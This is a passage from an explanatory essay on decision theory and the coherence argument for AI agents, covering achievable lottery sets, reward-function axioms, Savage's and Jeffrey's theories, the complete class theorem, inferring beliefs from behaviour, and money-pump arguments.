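The robot ranks A above B and B above off in both columns. This ranking alone is enough to predict its choice from the full set, but not its choice once the sure route to A is gone. Someone who watched the robot choose from the full set would learn that A has the highest utility, but nothing about how B compares with the gamble.

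Turner and Tadepalli cover many rules besides maximizing expected utility. With the original C and u, a satisficer that picks at random among lotteries worth at least 0.45 chooses A half the time and the gamble half the time, so it ends up off in a quarter of cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each lottery with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility divided by a "temperature", which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, it chooses A about 40 per cent of the time and off about 15 per cent. An agent that minimizes expected utility always chooses off. All of these rules depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries, though a consequentialist rule could also depend on other features, such as their spread.

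A consequentialist rule can't treat two policies differently when they lead to the same lottery. "Never touch the off switch, whatever happens" is therefore a consequentialist rule only if the outcomes record who touched the switch. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, assume that preferences between policies depend only on the distributions over histories that the policies produce. They use this assumption to answer a supposed counterexample, in which a designer insists on a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce the same distribution over histories, so on this assumption the designer can't prefer one to another. A designer who cares about the agent's character as well as its conduct would reject the assumption.

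### Why the achievable set matters more than the whole triangle

The VNM axioms cover every lottery in the triangle, but an agent can achieve only a few of them. The delivery robot can't guarantee a fast delivery or get a 0.9 chance of one. If it had circular preferences among lotteries like these, its behaviour in this building wouldn't reveal them. So an agent can violate the axioms and still act exactly like an expected-utility maximizer in every situation it meets. This weakens any inference from successful behaviour to full VNM-coherence, but it matters little for predicting what the agent will do in the same situations.

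Different utility functions can also lead to the same choice from C. If a fast delivery has utility 1 and getting stuck has utility 0, following the sign is the best policy for any utility of slow delivery between about 0.31 and 0.97. Below that range the robot should always take the lift, and above it the stairs. Within the range, an observer can't tell from the robot's choice whether it barely minds the delay or minds it a great deal. Measuring utility by the method in the previous section requires finding the robot's break-even gamble, which this environment may not offer.

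The rest of the triangle matters when the environment changes. Bowling and colleagues define an agent's goals over all distributions of histories, without reference to an environment, and the environment then determines which of those distributions are possible. This is the right approach for predicting what a robot will do in a new building, where preferences that had no effect in the old one may determine its behavior.

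Greater capability has a similar effect, because it enlarges C. If the sign by the lift were always right, following it would give (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the robot would never get stuck. The robot could still achieve every lottery it could before, because it could imitate the less reliable sign by deliberately misreading the perfect one, one time in ten. If it could also repair the lift, it could guarantee a fast delivery. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways to increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, all of which can be understood as enlarging C.

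Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given for the items in the player's inventory. It therefore can't reach outcomes in other rooms, even though the game allows them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can explore the whole level. The set of lotteries an agent can achieve thus depends on what the agent can find as well as on what is physically possible.

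A maximizer never does worse by its own standards when C grows, provided that the old policies still produce the same lotteries. But adding a bad lottery to C lowers the average result of an agent that chooses at random, and of a Boltzmann-rational one. Knowing that C has grown isn't enough to predict which lottery the agent will choose, although there are theorems about how often a larger part of C contains the favourite (see *Counting which achievable lotteries most utility functions favour*).

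### Randomizing, and why the best lottery is at a corner

If the delivery robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between always taking the lift and always taking the stairs, it produces the lottery (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), halfway between the lotteries of those two policies. An agent that can randomize and remember the result can produce any mixture of two lotteries it can achieve. C is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. The robot's C is a parallelogram inside the triangle, with one of the four policies in the table at each corner. Its centre is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so tossing a coin between following the sign and doing the opposite gives the same lottery as tossing one between the lift and the stairs.

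In a Markov decision process, the set of achievable visit distributions is a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. An occupancy measure, which counts visits to each pair of a state and an action, is often more convenient. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows how to recover a policy from any point in the set of occupancy measures when the task has a fixed number of steps. At each step and state, the policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits. The points in this set are exactly the occupancy measures that randomized policies can achieve.

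The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Any lottery in C is a mixture of corners, so at least one corner is at least as good. We can also see this in the triangle, where an expected-utility maximizer's indifference lines are straight and parallel. As such a line moves across C toward higher utility, it last touches C at a corner, or along a whole edge if it is parallel to that edge. An expected-utility maximizer may therefore randomize when there is a tie but never needs to.

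*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the corners of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the points produced by deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same correspondence for agents that care about long-run averages, under a condition on how the states connect. The cleaning robot that goes back and forth has a deterministic policy, but its visit distribution isn't a corner because visit distributions leave out the actions. A reward for moving would make going back and forth the only best policy, but no reward that depends only on the room can.

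Corners also determine which options an agent can give up without loss. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, considers a planner that has to decide which first actions to keep before it learns how much weight to put on each of several criteria. Yang proves that a smaller menu costs nothing, whatever the weights turn out to be, exactly when the remaining actions can still reach every corner of the original set. In one example, a dispatcher has four loading bays and two criteria:

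| Bay | Achievable scores on the two criteria |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| b | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| c | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| d | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The corners are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Bays a and b cover them all, and so do c and d, but no single bay does. The score (1, 2) lies on an edge, so it can tie for best but is never the only best score. If the dispatcher kept only bay a and later learned that the weights were −1 and 1, the best available total would be 1, from (1, 2), instead of 2, from (0, 2). Yang proves that checking whether a menu is lossless is coNP-complete when the planner has to find the corners in a large network of possible routes, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

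The argument about corners fails for an agent whose objective isn't an average of utilities. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants as many fast deliveries as possible, but won't accept a policy with more than a 5 per cent chance of getting stuck. The best policy is then to follow the sign with probability 5/6 and take the lift regardless of the sign with probability 1/6. This gives about a 73 per cent chance of a fast delivery and a 5 per cent chance of getting stuck, the most the owner will accept. The resulting lottery is partway along an edge of the parallelogram, so no utility function makes it the only best choice.

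As Bowling and colleagues point out, constraints like this can violate independence. The owner prefers following the sign to always taking the lift, because always taking the lift breaks the 5 per cent limit. But if the robot uses either policy only a quarter of the time and takes the stairs otherwise, both plans are within the limit. The lift plan has more fast deliveries, 20 per cent against 18, so the owner now prefers it.

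Milosevic and Scherf show that many objectives in reinforcement learning go beyond expected reward in a similar way, including some that encourage wide exploration or diverse behavior. They also find that this affects training less than one might expect, because common training methods change the policy in small steps, and close to the current policy any smooth objective behaves like an ordinary reward function. That reward function changes as the policy does, so the agent may be maximizing some reward at each step without any single reward function describing the whole process.

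### What a reward function adds to the axioms

If the outcomes are whole histories, the VNM axioms guarantee a utility for each history, but not that this utility is a sum of rewards for the individual steps. Suppose a robot visits two shops and should buy milk in exactly one of them. A utility of 1 for histories with one purchase and 0 for all others satisfies the axioms. A reward that depends only on the shop and on whether the robot buys milk there can't reproduce this utility, because buying in the second shop would have to get a higher reward than not buying if the robot has no milk yet, and a lower one if it does.

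Visit counts leave out the same information. One robot tosses a single coin to decide whether to buy milk in both shops or in neither. Another tosses a separate coin in each shop. Both robots buy milk half the time in each shop, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected reward for any reward function. But the first robot never achieves the goal of buying milk in exactly one shop, while the second achieves it half the time.

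The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when it holds. They observe that the VNM axioms are enough if rewards may depend on the whole history, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. They need a fifth axiom for a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, which they call a transition.

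To state it, let t·A be the lottery A with the transition t added to the front of every history. In the simplest case, the axiom requires that

½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A.

Suppose a robot is about to toss a coin between errands A and B, and one of the errands will begin with a ten-minute wait. The axiom requires the robot not to care which errand has the wait. In the general version, a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 describes how much the transition reduces the importance of what follows, and the two weights on each side become 1/(1+γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1+γ(t)). Taking expected utilities of both sides and multiplying by 1+γ(t) gives

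u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first transition, r(t) = u(t), plus the discounted utility of the rest. Repeating this step expresses the utility of the whole history as a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences over histories have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. A discount factor γ(t) of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, a constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounting, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode.

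For interactions with no fixed end, they weakly prefer one policy to another if the first produces at least as good a distribution over histories of length n for every n from some point onwards. If the lead keeps switching between two policies forever, neither is weakly preferred to the other, so preferences over policies can be incomplete even when preferences over finite histories are complete.

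In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) obtain a similar result from a more intuitive starting point and then add stronger conditions. In a version of their running example, a courier walks to a bridge through the park or along the road and then continues to a café or an office. Considered separately, the park is better than the road and the café is better than the office.

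Under the VNM axioms alone, the courier could prefer the café after walking through the park but the office after taking the road. Memorylessness rules this out by requiring that preferences between futures not depend on the past. The utility of a trajectory then takes the form r(t) + m(t)u(rest), where the multiplier m(t) is positive and can be greater than 1. (Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may exceed 1, leaving aside the case where γ(t) is 0.) A memoryless courier could still prefer the road and the office to the park and the café. This happens if the park has a small reward of its own but a low multiplier, which shrinks the value of everything after it.

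Additivity rules that out too. It requires that replacing one past with another make no difference to a comparison, even when the two futures are only parts of larger lotteries. All the multipliers can then be 1 and the utility is a plain sum of rewards, so a trajectory with two better halves is always better overall. Path-obliviousness is stronger still, requiring that only the start and the end matter. The courier must be indifferent between the park and the road, and the utility of a trajectory is a number for its final state minus a number for its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that path-obliviousness suits chess, where only winning counts, but not figure skating.

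These conditions greatly reduce how many numbers it takes to specify a utility function. With 21 checkpoints in a row and two routes from each to the next, there are 1,048,576 ways to get from the first to the last, and the VNM axioms allow a separate utility for each. Specifying memoryless preferences takes only two numbers for each of the 40 routes between neighbouring checkpoints. Additive preferences take one number per route, and path-oblivious preferences take one per checkpoint.

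Putting more information into the state can often repair a violation of these conditions. If the state records whether the robot already has milk, a reward for leaving the second shop with exactly one carton solves the shopping problem. This doesn't help if the preferences violate the VNM axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose it scores a policy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always adding 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while adding the opposite of what it received guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, and storing the number in the state does let a reward function make this policy optimal. But no reward function reproduces the agent's full ranking of lotteries,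 because penalizing variance violates independence.

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, it supports only the four VNM axioms. To apply results about agents with reward functions on states, we therefore need a further reason to expect an agent's preferences to be additive. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this requirement by working directly with C and u, where outcomes can be whole trajectories and their utilities can be any numbers.

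## Where the probabilities come from

The delivery robot's lotteries depend on how often the lift works and how often the sign beside it is right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities like these as given, which is reasonable for a roulette wheel, but nobody gives them to a robot in a new building. Step 4 of the coherence argument needs these probabilities to define its lotteries, so anyone who expects capable agents to maximize expected utility has to explain why such agents should have probabilities at all.

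One explanation derives the probabilities and utilities together from axioms about preferences between actions whose results depend on unknown facts. Another shows that if an agent avoids dominated policies, its policy is best for some assignment of probabilities.

### Savage's acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the theory, a state is a way the world could be in matters outside the agent's control, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. The robot's four policies are acts in this sense:

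| Act | Lift works, sign right | Lift works, sign wrong | Lift broken, sign right | Lift broken, sign wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | fast | slow | slow | stuck |
| Always take the lift | fast | fast | stuck | stuck |
| Always take the stairs | slow | slow | slow | slow |
| Do the opposite of the sign | slow | fast | stuck | slow |

No probabilities appear in the table. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to scale and shift, such that the agent ranks every act f by

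U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

The probabilities come from the robot's preferences between bets. If the robot would rather win a prize when the lift works than win the same prize when it is broken, it must think the lift is more likely to work than not. To get a number, suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and the robot doesn't care which of the 1,024 possible sequences it bets on. The robot then assigns each sequence a probability of 1/1,024. If it would rather bet on the lift working than on any 819 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 820 of them than on the lift working, its probability for a working lift is between 0.7998 and 0.8008, a range that more tosses would narrow.

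Two of Savage's axioms resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Preferences between acts must be complete and transitive, and when comparing two acts the agent must ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Savage called the second of these the sure-thing principle, and it corresponds to the independence axiom. Two more axioms ensure that the agent's bets show which events it considers more likely. The agent must rank the outcomes in the same order in every state it considers possible, and the size of the prize must not affect which event it would rather bet on. The last two axioms require that the agent isn't indifferent between all acts, and that the states can be divided finely enough, as the coin tosses divide them.

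To read beliefs off bets in this way, Savage has to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone is choosing whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so a person who would rather win a glass of it if the weather is hot than if it is cold may just enjoy it more in the heat, and may not think heat is more likely. The usual remedy is to describe the outcome more fully, as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and one of these now gives "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. More detailed outcomes create more of these impossible acts. Even the robot's three simple outcomes and four states give 3⁴ = 81 acts, including a fast delivery in every state, and the robot can perform only four of them.

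Savage's theory requires, for every outcome, a constant act that yields that outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu weaken this requirement in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they get essentially Savage's result from only two constant acts.

The states must also be independent of what the agent does. Suppose a smoker's utilities are 10 for a long life with cigarettes, 9 for a long life without them, 2 for a short life with them and 1 for a short life without. If the states are "long life" and "short life", smoking is better by 1 in both, so it has the higher expected utility whatever the probabilities of the states. This is bad advice, because smoking makes a short life more likely. Savage would need different states, such as how the smoker's body would react to cigarettes.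 The Encyclopedia objects that choosing suitable states requires knowing which facts the agent believes to be independent of its acts, although the theory was supposed to be a way to discover the agent's beliefs.

### Adding a roulette wheel

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation by giving the agent a roulette wheel, whose probabilities everyone agrees on, as well as a horse race in which nobody knows the horses' chances. The agent has preferences over gambles that award a lottery ticket depending on which horse wins, and over random choices between such gambles.

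Anscombe and Aumann assume that the agent satisfies the VNM axioms for both lotteries and gambles. They also assume that a better prize for one result of the race never makes a gamble worse, that a better prize for every result makes it better, and that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. From these assumptions they derive a unique probability for each horse.

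With the lift in place of the race, a ticket could give the drinker tea if the lift works and milk if it doesn't. Some spin of the wheel is exactly as good as this ticket. If that spin gives tea with probability 0.8 and milk otherwise, then 0.8 is the drinker's probability that the lift works. The opposite ticket, which gives tea if the lift is broken and milk if it works, must then be worth 0.2. If a fair coin decides which ticket the drinker gets, the chance of tea is one in two whether or not the lift works, so the toss is worth 0.5. The toss is also worth the average of the two tickets, so their values add up to 1.

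This is much shorter than Savage's proof, but it derives probabilities for the race only if the agent already accepts the wheel's probabilities. It also keeps Savage's assumption about outcomes, so tea has to be at least as good as milk whichever horse wins.

### Propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1965) dropped the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. In Jeffrey's theory, agents have preferences between propositions, such as "it rains" or "I smoke". The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways p could be true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

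Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p), summed over the ways pᵢ.

Suppose the smoker has a 50 per cent chance of a long life if they smoke and an 80 per cent chance if they don't. The desirability of smoking is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and that of not smoking is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4. The smoker should quit, and can describe the problem in the obvious way.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem. It requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy averaging, which means that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is never better than both or worse than both. Another axiom, impartiality, gives a consistent test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it". Finally, every proposition must be divisible into more specific ones, for example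 by adding the result of a coin toss.

These axioms don't determine the agent's beliefs. Suppose one agent gives sun a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 3, and rain a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −2. Another gives sun a probability of 0.7 and a desirability of 12/7, and rain 0.3 and −4. For any proposition built from the weather and some coin tosses, if the first agent's desirability is D, the second agent's is D/(1 + D/4). This expression increases as D goes from −2 to 3, so the agents rank all these propositions in the same order, even though they disagree about whether sun or rain is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce doesn't consider this a defect, because he thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to settle a person's beliefs. He would add axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely. Richard Bradley instead gets unique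 probabilities by adding conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, I will be late."

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions and doesn't have to rank acts it considers impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that probabilities for one's own acts make sense. The theory also doesn't specify how to choose between acts. Maximizing desirability treats an act as evidence about the world, so it can wrongly advise against smoking when smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and early death. A causal decision theorist can use the same propositions but asks what the act causes.

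### The complete class theorem

All three theories require the agent to have preferences between things it may never be able to choose. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, involves only the policies available to the agent. Yudkowsky cites it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) prefers it to arguments about hypothetical bets, which the agent may never face.

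Suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel to a building where either the north door or the south door is open, but it doesn't know which. Going north is worth 4 if the north door is open and 0 otherwise, or (4, 0) for short. Going south is worth (0, 4). Leaving the parcel at the gate is worth (1, 1).

```
utility if the south door is open

 4  S
 3  |           H
 2  |       M
 1  |   G
 0  +---+---+---+---N
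    0   1   2   3   4

utility if the north door is open
```

N is going north, S is going south, and G is leaving the parcel at the gate. Neither N nor S dominates G, since N is worse than G if the south door is open, and S is worse than G if the north door is open. But the robot can toss a coin to choose between the doors. This gives M = (2, 2), which is better than G whichever door is open.

No probabilities make G the best choice either. If the north door is open with probability q, going north is worth 4q and going south is worth 4(1−q). At least one of these is always 2 or more, while the gate is always worth 1.

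Now suppose a porter at the gate will take the parcel in, so that leaving it there, marked H, is worth (3, 3). H is better than going north if 4q < 3, and better than going south if 4(1−q) < 3. It is therefore the best policy for every q from 1/4 to 3/4, with ties at the two ends. No mixture of N and S dominates H, because the two numbers for any such mixture add up to 4, while those for H add up to 6.

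The complete class theorem generalizes this. When there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent can randomize, any policy that no other policy dominates is a best policy for some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the states. The proof has three steps:

1. Give each policy a vector of expected utilities, one for each state. The set V of achievable vectors is convex because the agent can randomize, just like the achievable set of lotteries in the previous section.
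2. Let v be the vector of an undominated policy, and let B be the set of all vectors that are better than v in every state. B is also convex, and it has no point in common with V, because such a point would dominate v.
3. A flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. In two dimensions it is a line, and in general a hyperplane. It corresponds to a list of weights, one per state, such that the weighted sum of any vector in B is at least that of any vector in V. None of the weights can be negative, because B contains vectors with arbitrarily large numbers in any position, and a negative weight would make their sums arbitrarily low. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1, like probabilities. Vectors in B come as close to v as we like, so v's own weighted sum is also at least that of any vector in V.

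In the diagram, the boundary for H is a line that touches V at H and slopes downwards, with N and S on or below it. Its slope can vary, so a range of priors fits.

The argument allows some weights to be zero. With finitely many options, the weights can always be chosen to be all positive, but not always with infinitely many. For example, a forecaster might be allowed to give any number from 0 to 1 as the probability of heads, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Answering 0 is undominated, because every other answer does worse if the coin lands tails, but it is best only for someone who is certain of tails and so gives heads zero weight. Conversely, a policy that is best for an all-positive prior is always undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher average under that prior.

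The theorem constrains an agent more when it is applied to several decisions together. Suppose the robot has two parcels to deliver and their utilities add. It takes the first to the north door and the second to the south door, although it could leave both with the porter at the gate. Each choice is undominated by itself, but the first makes sense only if q is at least 3/4, and the second only if q is at most 1/4. The two choices together are worth 4 whichever door is open, while leaving both parcels with the porter is worth 6. An agent that avoids dominated policies must therefore act on the same probabilities in all its decisions.

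But these probabilities can be badly wrong. Taking both parcels north is undominated even if the north door is open only one day a year. The theorem shows that some prior fits the policy, but it gives no reason to expect that prior to be accurate.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Each vector in the proof consists of utilities, so the agent must already have a utility function within each state. Demski's basic version simply assumes one. Demski then shows how to derive it instead, by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem separately in every state, but this assumes all four VNM axioms there. An agent that can't compare a fast delivery that scratches the floor with a slow one that doesn't has no single vector for either policy, and the proof can't start. The complete class theorem therefore can't show that avoiding dominated strategies forces an agent to have complete preferences.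 (Critics conclude that no theorem gets the coherence argument from dominated strategies to expected utility. See *Money pumps and the case for transitivity and independence*.)

Demski also sketches a version that needs fewer assumptions. If each possible result of a coin toss counts as part of the state, any agent that violates independence has a dominated policy, so the argument doesn't need independence as a separate assumption. It doesn't need continuity either, if some utilities are allowed to be infinite. But it still starts from a ranking of the options in every state.

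The proof also doesn't depend on the weights being beliefs. Demski points out that the positions in the vector could stand for people instead of states. If the first number is Ann's utility and the second is Ben's, the same argument shows that an undominated decision maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, where the weights describe how much each person counts. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 doesn't change the preferences they represent, and if we also divide his weight by 10, the group's decisions stay the same. We can rescale a state's utilities and weight in a similar way, which makes it difficult to say what an agent believes.

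### The same choices from different beliefs

Suppose the robot's probabilities are 0.8 for a working lift and 0.2 for a broken one. A second robot considers the two equally likely but cares more about what happens on days when the lift works. Its utilities are the first robot's multiplied by 1.6 on those days and by 0.4 on the others. Since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the two robots assign the same expected utility to every act. They will accept the same bets and make the same deliveries, so we can't distinguish them by their choices.

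Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, states the general identity. For any probabilities p and q that are positive in every state,

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)).

An agent with beliefs p and utility u therefore behaves exactly like one with beliefs q whose utility in state s is u multiplied by p(s)/q(s). We could describe all agents that satisfy Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the utility function is the same in every state. His axioms don't guarantee this, because they require only that the agent rank outcomes and bets consistently, which both robots do. Baccelli argues that stronger axioms of the same type wouldn't help, because the missing assumption can't be stated in terms of preferences between acts.

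Even choices that suggest a probability of zero are ambiguous. Someone who takes no precautions against a flood may be certain that it won't happen, or may think that if it did, nothing would matter any more. Baccelli also describes representations in which the probabilities and utilities both vary with the act, but the variations cancel out.

A person's choices reveal more about their utilities than about their beliefs. Multiplying all of a state's utilities by the same positive number leaves the order and relative spacing of the outcomes unchanged, so in any state the person doesn't ignore, their choices still reveal how they would trade a slow delivery against a risk of getting stuck. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about choices between acts, because every representation predicts the same choices. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether an AI system took a risk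 because it thought an accident was unlikely or because it didn't mind having one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also drop the assumption that the agent is maximizing something. They suppose that an observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and wants to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into actions. If the robot always takes the stairs, it may want to take them and be good at getting what it wants, want to avoid them and be perfectly bad at it, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and explanations like the fixed rule are among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude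 that the observer needs assumptions that can't come from observation. If the coherence argument succeeds, it supplies the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants, but the trade-off between beliefs and utilities would remain.

### Recovering a world-model when the utility is known

If the utilities are fixed in advance, we can infer much more about a person's beliefs from their behaviour. For this case, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) ask when some set of beliefs could justify the sure amounts that a person treats as equivalent to various uncertain acts. Suppose someone who cares only about average winnings values at $30 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and at $60 a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. The first value implies a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the second a 60 per cent chance of dry weather. These chances don't add up to 100 per cent, so no single probability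 justifies both values.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows how much an experimenter could learn from an agent with a known utility function by changing its environment. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 1 to the robot, a slow one 0.5 and getting stuck 0. The experimenter covers the sign and tells the robot that the lift will be disabled with probability α and otherwise left alone. If an untouched lift works with probability w, taking the lift has an expected utility of (1−α)w, and taking the stairs has a utility of 0.5. As α increases from 0, an optimal robot switches from the lift to the stairs when these are equal. If it switches at α = 0.375, then w = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

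The general method repeats this step with many different interventions. Each one changes a variable in the environment or hides something from the agent, and the agent always knows which intervention is in force. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the type they consider, the optimal responses to all mixtures of these interventions determine the probabilities and causal structure of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its responses determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

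This gives a different reason to attribute probabilities to capable agents, and unlike the complete class theorem, it ties those probabilities to the world. A robot that thought the lift worked only 60 per cent of the time would switch to the stairs at α = 0.17 and take the wrong route for every α from there to 0.375. Only an agent whose choices reflect an accurate model does well under every intervention. As Levine notes, however, the result doesn't show whether or how the agent represents such a model internally.

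The calculation of w used a value of 0.5 for a slow delivery. If that value were 0.4, the same switch would imply that the lift works 64 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.6, 96 per cent. The experimenter could try to measure the value separately by controlling the lift completely and making it work with a known probability. But this repeats Anscombe and Aumann's use of the roulette wheel, and it assumes that the robot cares equally about deliveries whether the experimenter or chance decides the state of the lift. Levine concludes that one cannot recover both an agent's goal and its world-model from its behaviour without further assumptions.

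Richens and Everitt's theorem also excludes most of what an AI agent does over time, because it covers only decisions that don't affect the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's utility. It covers taking a lift, which doesn't change whether the lift works, but not repairing one. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), deals with agents that pursue goals over many steps. According to Levine's summary, if an agent can handle a large enough family of such goals, its policy alone determines the probabilities with which its actions change the state of the world. For goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making the chain four times as long halves the error. This holds even for agents that usually fail.

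## Money pumps and the case for transitivity and independence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not explain why a capable agent should satisfy its axioms. According to the coherence argument, the agent should satisfy them because it would lose something by violating them. The usual way to show this is with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

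### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose a drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and would pay more than a penny for each improvement. The drinker starts with a cup of tea. A trader offers milk for the tea and a penny, and the drinker accepts. The trader then offers coffee for the milk and a penny, and finally tea for the coffee and a penny. The drinker accepts both offers and ends up with tea again, three pennies poorer.

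People can arrive at cyclic preferences for sensible reasons. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends all four VNM axioms, describes a candidate choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500, but the higher salary when it is $1,000. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back to the original offer and has lost $60.

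This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the drinker knows about all three offers, they can reason backwards from the last one. They would trade the coffee for tea at the end, so accepting the coffee means finishing with tea and three pennies poorer. Keeping the milk is better, so the drinker buys the milk, refuses the coffee, and has paid a penny for something they prefer to tea.

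Gustafsson changes the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. The drinker has tea and knows the whole sequence, which ends as soon as they accept something:

```
Offer 1: pay a penny to end the offers --yes--> tea, minus a penny
   | no
Offer 2: swap the tea for coffee --------yes--> coffee
   | no
Offer 3: swap the tea for milk ----------yes--> milk
   | no
  tea
```

At offer 3 the drinker would take the milk. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between coffee and milk, and the drinker would take the coffee. That makes offer 1 a choice between coffee and tea minus a penny, so the drinker pays the penny. They could have kept the tea for nothing by refusing all three offers. If the drinker's preferences stay the same however much money they have, a longer sequence of offers can make them pay over a million dollars to keep their tea.

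Reasoning backwards often requires an agent to trust its future choices even after it has made a mistake, which is a questionable requirement. The new sequence avoids this problem because the drinker accepts the first offer. Gustafsson shows that the drinker needs to trust only the choices they would make at points they can reach without a mistake.

The pump rules out cycles of strict preference, but the transitivity axiom rules out more. Someone who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. Gustafsson turns preferences like these into a strict cycle. Suppose the drinker is indifferent between tea and coffee and between coffee and milk, but prefers milk to tea, and consider three tickets:

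| Ticket | If sunny | If cloudy | If rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | coffee | milk |
| 2 | coffee | milk | tea |
| 3 | milk | tea | coffee |

Ticket 1 is as good as ticket 2 in sun and cloud, and better in rain. Likewise, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 in one kind of weather and as good in the other two, and the same is true of ticket 3 compared with ticket 1. The drinker therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the trader can sell tickets instead of drinks. This doesn't work on a drinker who has no view on how milk compares with tea, so the full case for transitivity depends on completeness (see *Agents without complete or continuous preferences*).

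### Allais's two choices

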